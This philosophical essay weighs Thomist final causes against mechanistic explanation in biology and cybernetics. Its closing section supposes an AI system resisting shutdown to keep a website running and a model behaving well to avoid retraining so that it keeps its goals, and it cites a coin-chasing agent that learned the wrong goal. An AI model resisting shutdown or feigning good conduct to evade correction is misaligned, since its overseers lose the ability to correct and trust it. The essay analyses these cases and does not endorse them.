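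A thermostat unplugged at 15 degrees is like the builder who stops halfway. But a thermostat holding the room at 20 has already reached its end and continues, much as someone goes on seeing. Aristotle's test therefore does not exclude it, so Polo has to rely on the word "native", which brings back the distinction between nature and art.

The biologist George Gaylord Simpson complained that people who believed in final causes used them to "explain" whatever they could not explain by ordinary causes. Moreno (1990), in *Finality and Intelligibility in Biological Evolution*, answers that final causes do not compete with efficient causes, the ordinary kind. On Aquinas's view, the end is the reason an agent acts, but it does not carry out the action, and without an acting agent there is no final cause. Moreno remarks that an agent that fails to reach its end has still acted for it. If he is right,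 a Thomist who says that a thrush flies south to escape the winter must still explain how its senses, nerves and muscles produce the flight.

Tkacz (2013), in *Thomistic Reflections on Teleology and Contemporary Biological Research*, argues that biologists who reject final causes rely on them anyway. His main example is a 1964 study of the praying mantis by the biologist Crawford Holling. From the geometry of the mantis's foreleg, Holling calculated the largest prey it could grip. He reasoned that catching prey close to this size would give the mantis the most energy for its effort, and observation confirmed that mantises most often attack prey of that size.

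Biologists call this an optimality model. Tkacz points out that to call something optimal we need a standard from outside the scale of possibilities. On a scale of birth weights from one to ten pounds, ten is the maximum, but if seven is the *best*, it is because a baby of that weight has the best chance of living and growing. Similarly, a certain size of prey is best because it helps the mantis to live and flourish, which Tkacz takes to be the final cause of its behaviour.

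The mathematics alone does not show that anything has an end. A marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point, and we can calculate where that is without supposing that the marble is trying to get there. Some physicists, however, have seen ends in such mathematics. INTERS's *Finalism* (2009), an article in an encyclopedia of religion and science, quotes Max Planck as seeing a final cause in the principle of least action, a similar rule about the paths that bodies take. Tkacz could answer that the bottom of the bowl is only the lowest point, not the best one. But then his argument would depend on food being good for the mantis, not on the use of an optimality model.

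Reductionists say that such models only stand in for facts about genes and selection that nobody has managed to measure. Tkacz objects that if biologists can describe adaptation only in terms of ends, they have no grounds for calling the ends unreal. He is right that the ends need not be unreal, but they could still be reducible, even if biologists cannot do without them in practice. An engineer cannot track every molecule in a boiler and has to talk about its temperature, which is real even though it depends entirely on what the molecules do. A Thomist could say the same about ends, though Tkacz himself insists that they are irreducible.

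Laracy and Laracy (2021), in *Reconceiving Cybernetics in Light of Thomistic Realism*, are more critical. They object that Wiener and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby treated organisms and complex machines as systems of the same kind. A machine's parts regulate one another only because somebody arranged them that way. Anyone who models a living thing on such a machine will tend to think that its purpose also comes from whoever is studying it. The Laracys believe this happened around 1970, when some cyberneticians turned to studying observers. One of them, Heinz von Foerster, said that the world as we perceive it is our own invention. The Laracys want to keep cybernetics as a branch of engineering, useful for artificial hearts, for example, and to use philosophy to decide what purposes it should serve.

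The Laracys may be right about the history, but the 1943 definition does not imply von Foerster's conclusion. We can agree with Rosenblueth and colleagues that cats and torpedoes both correct their course without thinking that an observer gave the cat its purpose. The Laracys' criticism applies to people who say that a cat is *nothing more* than a system that corrects its course.

### Which mechanistic claims a Thomist can accept

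Aquinas could accept that feedback explains how a system reaches its goal. He held that an agent can reach its end only if certain things are in place first. A thrush cannot get to Central America through crosswinds without some way of correcting its course, so a Thomist should expect it to have one. But Aquinas would deny that having a goal *consists* in using feedback, because he held that fire acts for an end without correcting anything. A Thomist can accept even the 1943 definition by reading "teleological" as a name for one way of pursuing a goal.

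INTERS makes a stronger claim about feedforward, in which a system acts on a prediction before any error has occurred. Feedback is like chasing a fugitive and turning whenever he turns, while feedforward is like waiting for him at a place he has to pass. According to INTERS, we can understand feedforward only in terms of ends, and it partly answers the objection about backward causation. But the prediction exists before the fugitive arrives and sends the pursuer to the right place as an ordinary efficient cause, which a mechanist can also accept.

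Rosenblueth and colleagues also thought that we can study purpose without studying causes, but a Thomist needs to qualify this. Aquinas infers that things have ends from what they always or usually do, so he has no objection to observing first. Tkacz describes three phases of research in Aristotle's tradition, in which investigators reason from an effect to its possible causes, test these until one is left, and then use that cause to explain the effect. The behaviouristic method would serve well for much of the first phase. But a Thomist cannot stop there, because in Aquinas's sense an end helps to explain *why* a thing acts. Thomists also need to study a thing's internal structure. Aristotle criticised earlier writers on breathing both for not describing lungs and gills well enough and for not asking why animals have them.

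A Thomist can fairly easily accept Mayr's claim that a material program exists before an organism reaches its goal, since Aquinas also placed the end in the agent beforehand. It should not matter that the program is material, because Tkacz reports that Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, insisted that organisms are basically material. A Thomist can therefore treat DNA as one of the means by which a thrush's form acts.

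However, the program does not replace the end. A bird with a program for reaching Central America is trying to reach Central America, not the program. Mayr wrote as if putting the goal in the program made a final cause unnecessary. A Thomist would say, as Hulswit does, that we cannot identify the program without saying what kind of result it is for.

The claim that inanimate processes have no ends contradicts Aquinas more directly. Tkacz tries to avoid the conflict by matching Mayr's teleomatic processes to what Aristotle said happens "by necessity", and teleonomic ones to what happens "for the sake of something". On this reading, a river flows to the sea by necessity and only living things act for ends. But Tkacz supports the comparison by quoting Aquinas's argument that *every* agent acts for an end, and a river that wears away its banks is an agent. INTERS is closer to Aquinas because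 it counts teleomatic processes as a simple kind of finalism, which has a definite term but not necessarily a goal that benefits anything.

Thomists could say that the river has an end only in the stripped-down sense. Mayr might then agree about the river and object only to the word "end". Thomists could instead give up the claim that inanimate things have ends. They would then lose the universal claim that every agent acts for an end, but they could still say that thrushes have ends. They might also keep the Fifth Way, because an argument about natural bodies that lack intelligence could begin with plants.

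Tkacz is willing to do without the cosmic drive toward perfection that Mayr rejected. But Aquinas believed that God directs all things to their ends, so if Mayr meant that the universe has no purpose of any kind, a Thomist must disagree with him.

McMullin (1998), in *Evolutionary contingency and the purpose of the cosmos*, asks whether chance in evolution removes purpose from the cosmos, as some people think. Aquinas would say that it does not. According to INTERS, he holds that providence brings about some things through necessary causes and others through contingent ones, and that chance events fall under it too. George (2024), in *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design?*, similarly finds that Aquinas allows a living thing to result from chance at one level and finality at another. The mutations that first helped thrushes to migrate could therefore be accidents in biological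 terms and still be part of God's plan.

Almost any course of evolution would be compatible with this answer, so the actual course gives it little support. The Dominican philosopher Wallace, in *The Modeling of Nature*, admits that it is not easy to say whether evolution is directed toward a goal. INTERS also acknowledges that parasites, cruelty and poorly adapted organs are a serious difficulty, and suggests that God governs for the good of the whole rather than for the best design of each part. Thomists can agree with Mayr that biologists have no use for cosmic purpose, but they cannot agree that biology has shown there is none.

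### Whether a complete mechanism makes ends idle

A mechanist could accept all these compromises and still think that ends explain nothing. Suppose a biologist knows every step of a thrush's flight on one October night, from the light that reaches its eyes to the signals in its nerves and the beating of its wings. When the wind pushes the bird off course, the biologist knows exactly which cells respond and how they turn it back. Every event has an efficient cause that is enough to produce it, so the biologist could account for the whole flight without mentioning that the bird is heading for Central America.

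This is a stronger challenge than the objection about backward causation. Placing the end in the bird beforehand, as an inclination or a program, does not answer it, because the mechanist will say that whatever is in the bird acts as an efficient cause. Moreno's claim that the end is the reason the agent acts is not enough either, because we still need to know what such a reason adds once we know what made the agent act.

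Thomists usually reply that the end explains why these causes are ordered to this result. Tkacz illustrates this with Aristotle's example of teeth. An investigator can find out what a carnivore's front teeth are made of, how they grow and what shape they are, and still have only a disjointed account. These facts fit together once we see that the animal has to cut meat into pieces it can digest. Similarly, a migrating bird needs fuel, an urge to leave and a way to keep its direction. Each depends on different processes in its body, and if we describe only those processes, it looks like a coincidence that the bird has all three in the same few weeks.

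The mechanist can answer that selection explains the apparent coincidence. Birds that had all three left more descendants than birds that lacked one, so thrushes now inherit them together. A thermostat's parts work together because an engineer connected them. Both answers explain the order among the causes by earlier causes, so the end again seems to add nothing to the explanation.

The appeal to design helps the mechanist less than it seems to. The engineer connected the thermostat's parts because she wanted it to keep a room warm, so the explanation includes an end she had in mind. The mechanist can add that her wanting is a state of her brain, but must then explain why human brains are organised so that people can plan and build, and that explanation probably leads back to selection.

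The appeal to selection is much stronger. INTERS argues against it with an example from Ayala. We can replace "I have lungs in order to breathe" with "I breathe thanks to my lungs, and so I survive". The sentence "The foetus develops lungs in order to breathe after birth" is harder to replace in this way, because the foetus is not breathing yet. But a defender of selection can reply that foetuses develop lungs because earlier foetuses that did so were able to breathe after birth, survived and had children.

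INTERS also considers the objection that selection is blind because it would have preserved a useful trait even if the problem that the trait solves never came up again. It replies that nature improves the process of selection itself. For example, some organisms can vary how fast their genes mutate, which helps their descendants explore new possibilities. This makes evolution more complicated than simple trial and error, but no less blind. If such an ability has spread through selection, it did so because it helped earlier organisms, not because it will help later ones.

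A better Thomist reply is that selection can work only on things that already have definite powers. Muscles must be able to contract, and cells must be able to copy DNA, before one thrush can leave more young than another. Selection can therefore explain why thrushes have one combination of powers rather than another, but not why anything has a power to produce a definite result at all.

A mechanist can explain many powers by more basic ones, such as the power of a muscle by the behaviour of its molecules. But at the most basic powers, the two sides return to the dispute between Aquinas and Ockham over whether a power's being directed toward a result is a further fact about it. An experiment probably could not decide this, since both sides expect the same results, such as fire heating things.

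Thomists and mechanists also mean different things by "explain". Moreno accepts that ends do not act, but a Thomist can still explain a group of causes by what they achieve together. Darwinians can use ends in this way too, as Ayala did.

Thomists and selected-effect theorists still disagree about more than words, because they differ on whether an end depends on what a thing is or on how things of its kind came to exist. If lightning assembled a thrush in a swamp and the bird flew south in autumn, its flight would have no purpose on the selected-effect theory. A Thomist who believed that the bird had the nature of a thrush would say that it flew south for the same end as any other thrush.

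For ordinary thrushes, selection explains the order among the causes so well that a Thomist can no longer argue from that order alone. The argument about powers still holds, but it supports ends only in the minimal sense. To show that the thrush has an end in a fuller sense, the Thomist must also argue that living things have natures of their own and that escaping the winter is good for a thing with the thrush's nature.

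### Predicting a machine without an end of its own

Thomists who deny that a machine has an end of its own can still expect it to steer reliably toward a result and resist disturbance. To predict whether a room will be warm at six o'clock, one needs to know about the thermostat, the heater and the weather, but not whose end the warmth is. The Laracys hold that people impose a machine's purpose on it from outside. They also praise the engineering of artificial hearts, which doctors give to patients because they expect the hearts to keep pumping.

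A machine can be dangerous without having an end of its own. Wiener had warned that automatic machines might leave ordinary people with no work that anyone would pay for. Allers called the dangers "very real and imminent" in the same review in which he denied that a machine could ever be a free agent.

An AI system may therefore resist being switched off even if it has no goals of its own. Suppose that a system has the task of keeping a website running, and that it chooses whatever actions it predicts will make this most likely. If it predicts that the website will go down when someone switches the system off, it will favour actions that prevent the shutdown, unless something in its training or instructions counts against them. This holds whether keeping the website up is the system's own end or only its owner's. Whether an actual system would behave like this depends on whether it chooses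 its actions in this way, which is a question about how it works.

Thomists could make the opposite mistake of inferring that, because people impose an AI system's ends, the system will pursue what they intended. The coin agent is a counterexample. Thomists should predict that it will run past the coin, regardless of how they classify its tendency to run right.

Some Thomist claims seem to limit what machines will ever do. Aquinas held that only a being with reason can grasp an end as an end, and Polo argues that the human intellect is not the form of any bodily organ. A Thomist who accepts this may conclude that no computer will ever understand what it is pursuing. To predict a machine's behaviour from this, we also need to know what a system could not do without such understanding.

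Polo suggests a possible answer, which is that habits such as virtues are a kind of feedback that machines cannot have, because they improve a person's power to act and let him pursue higher ends. Training also improves what a network can do, so learning alone no longer separates people from machines. But Polo adds that a free being makes its own improvement one of its ends. A Thomist might predict that no AI system will ever do this, though GLM-5.3 already writes at times about what kind of agent it wants to be. The Thomist can reply that it is only imitating someone who chooses, and this may be true. But if a machine could imitate choosing perfectly, denying that it really chooses would not help us predict its behaviour.

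Thomists might also expect an AI system's goals to be easy to replace, since no nature fixes them. The coin experiment gives this some support, because a small change to the training levels greatly changed what the agent learned. But the experiment altered the training from the start, so it doesn't show how easily people can change a goal that a system already has. A model that behaved well in order to avoid retraining might keep its goals for a long time, even without a nature in Aquinas's sense. Researchers would have to test this by trying to change the model's goals.

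The metaphysics matters more for how people should treat a machine than for predicting what it will do. If Aquinas is right that what is good for a thing depends on its natural inclinations, a system with no end of its own has no good of its own, and switching it off cannot harm it, though it may harm its users. The Laracys therefore want engineers to build machines that help people and the rest of nature flourish. Someone who believed that an AI system had an end of its own would have to consider its good as well, even if it behaved exactly like a system that had none.
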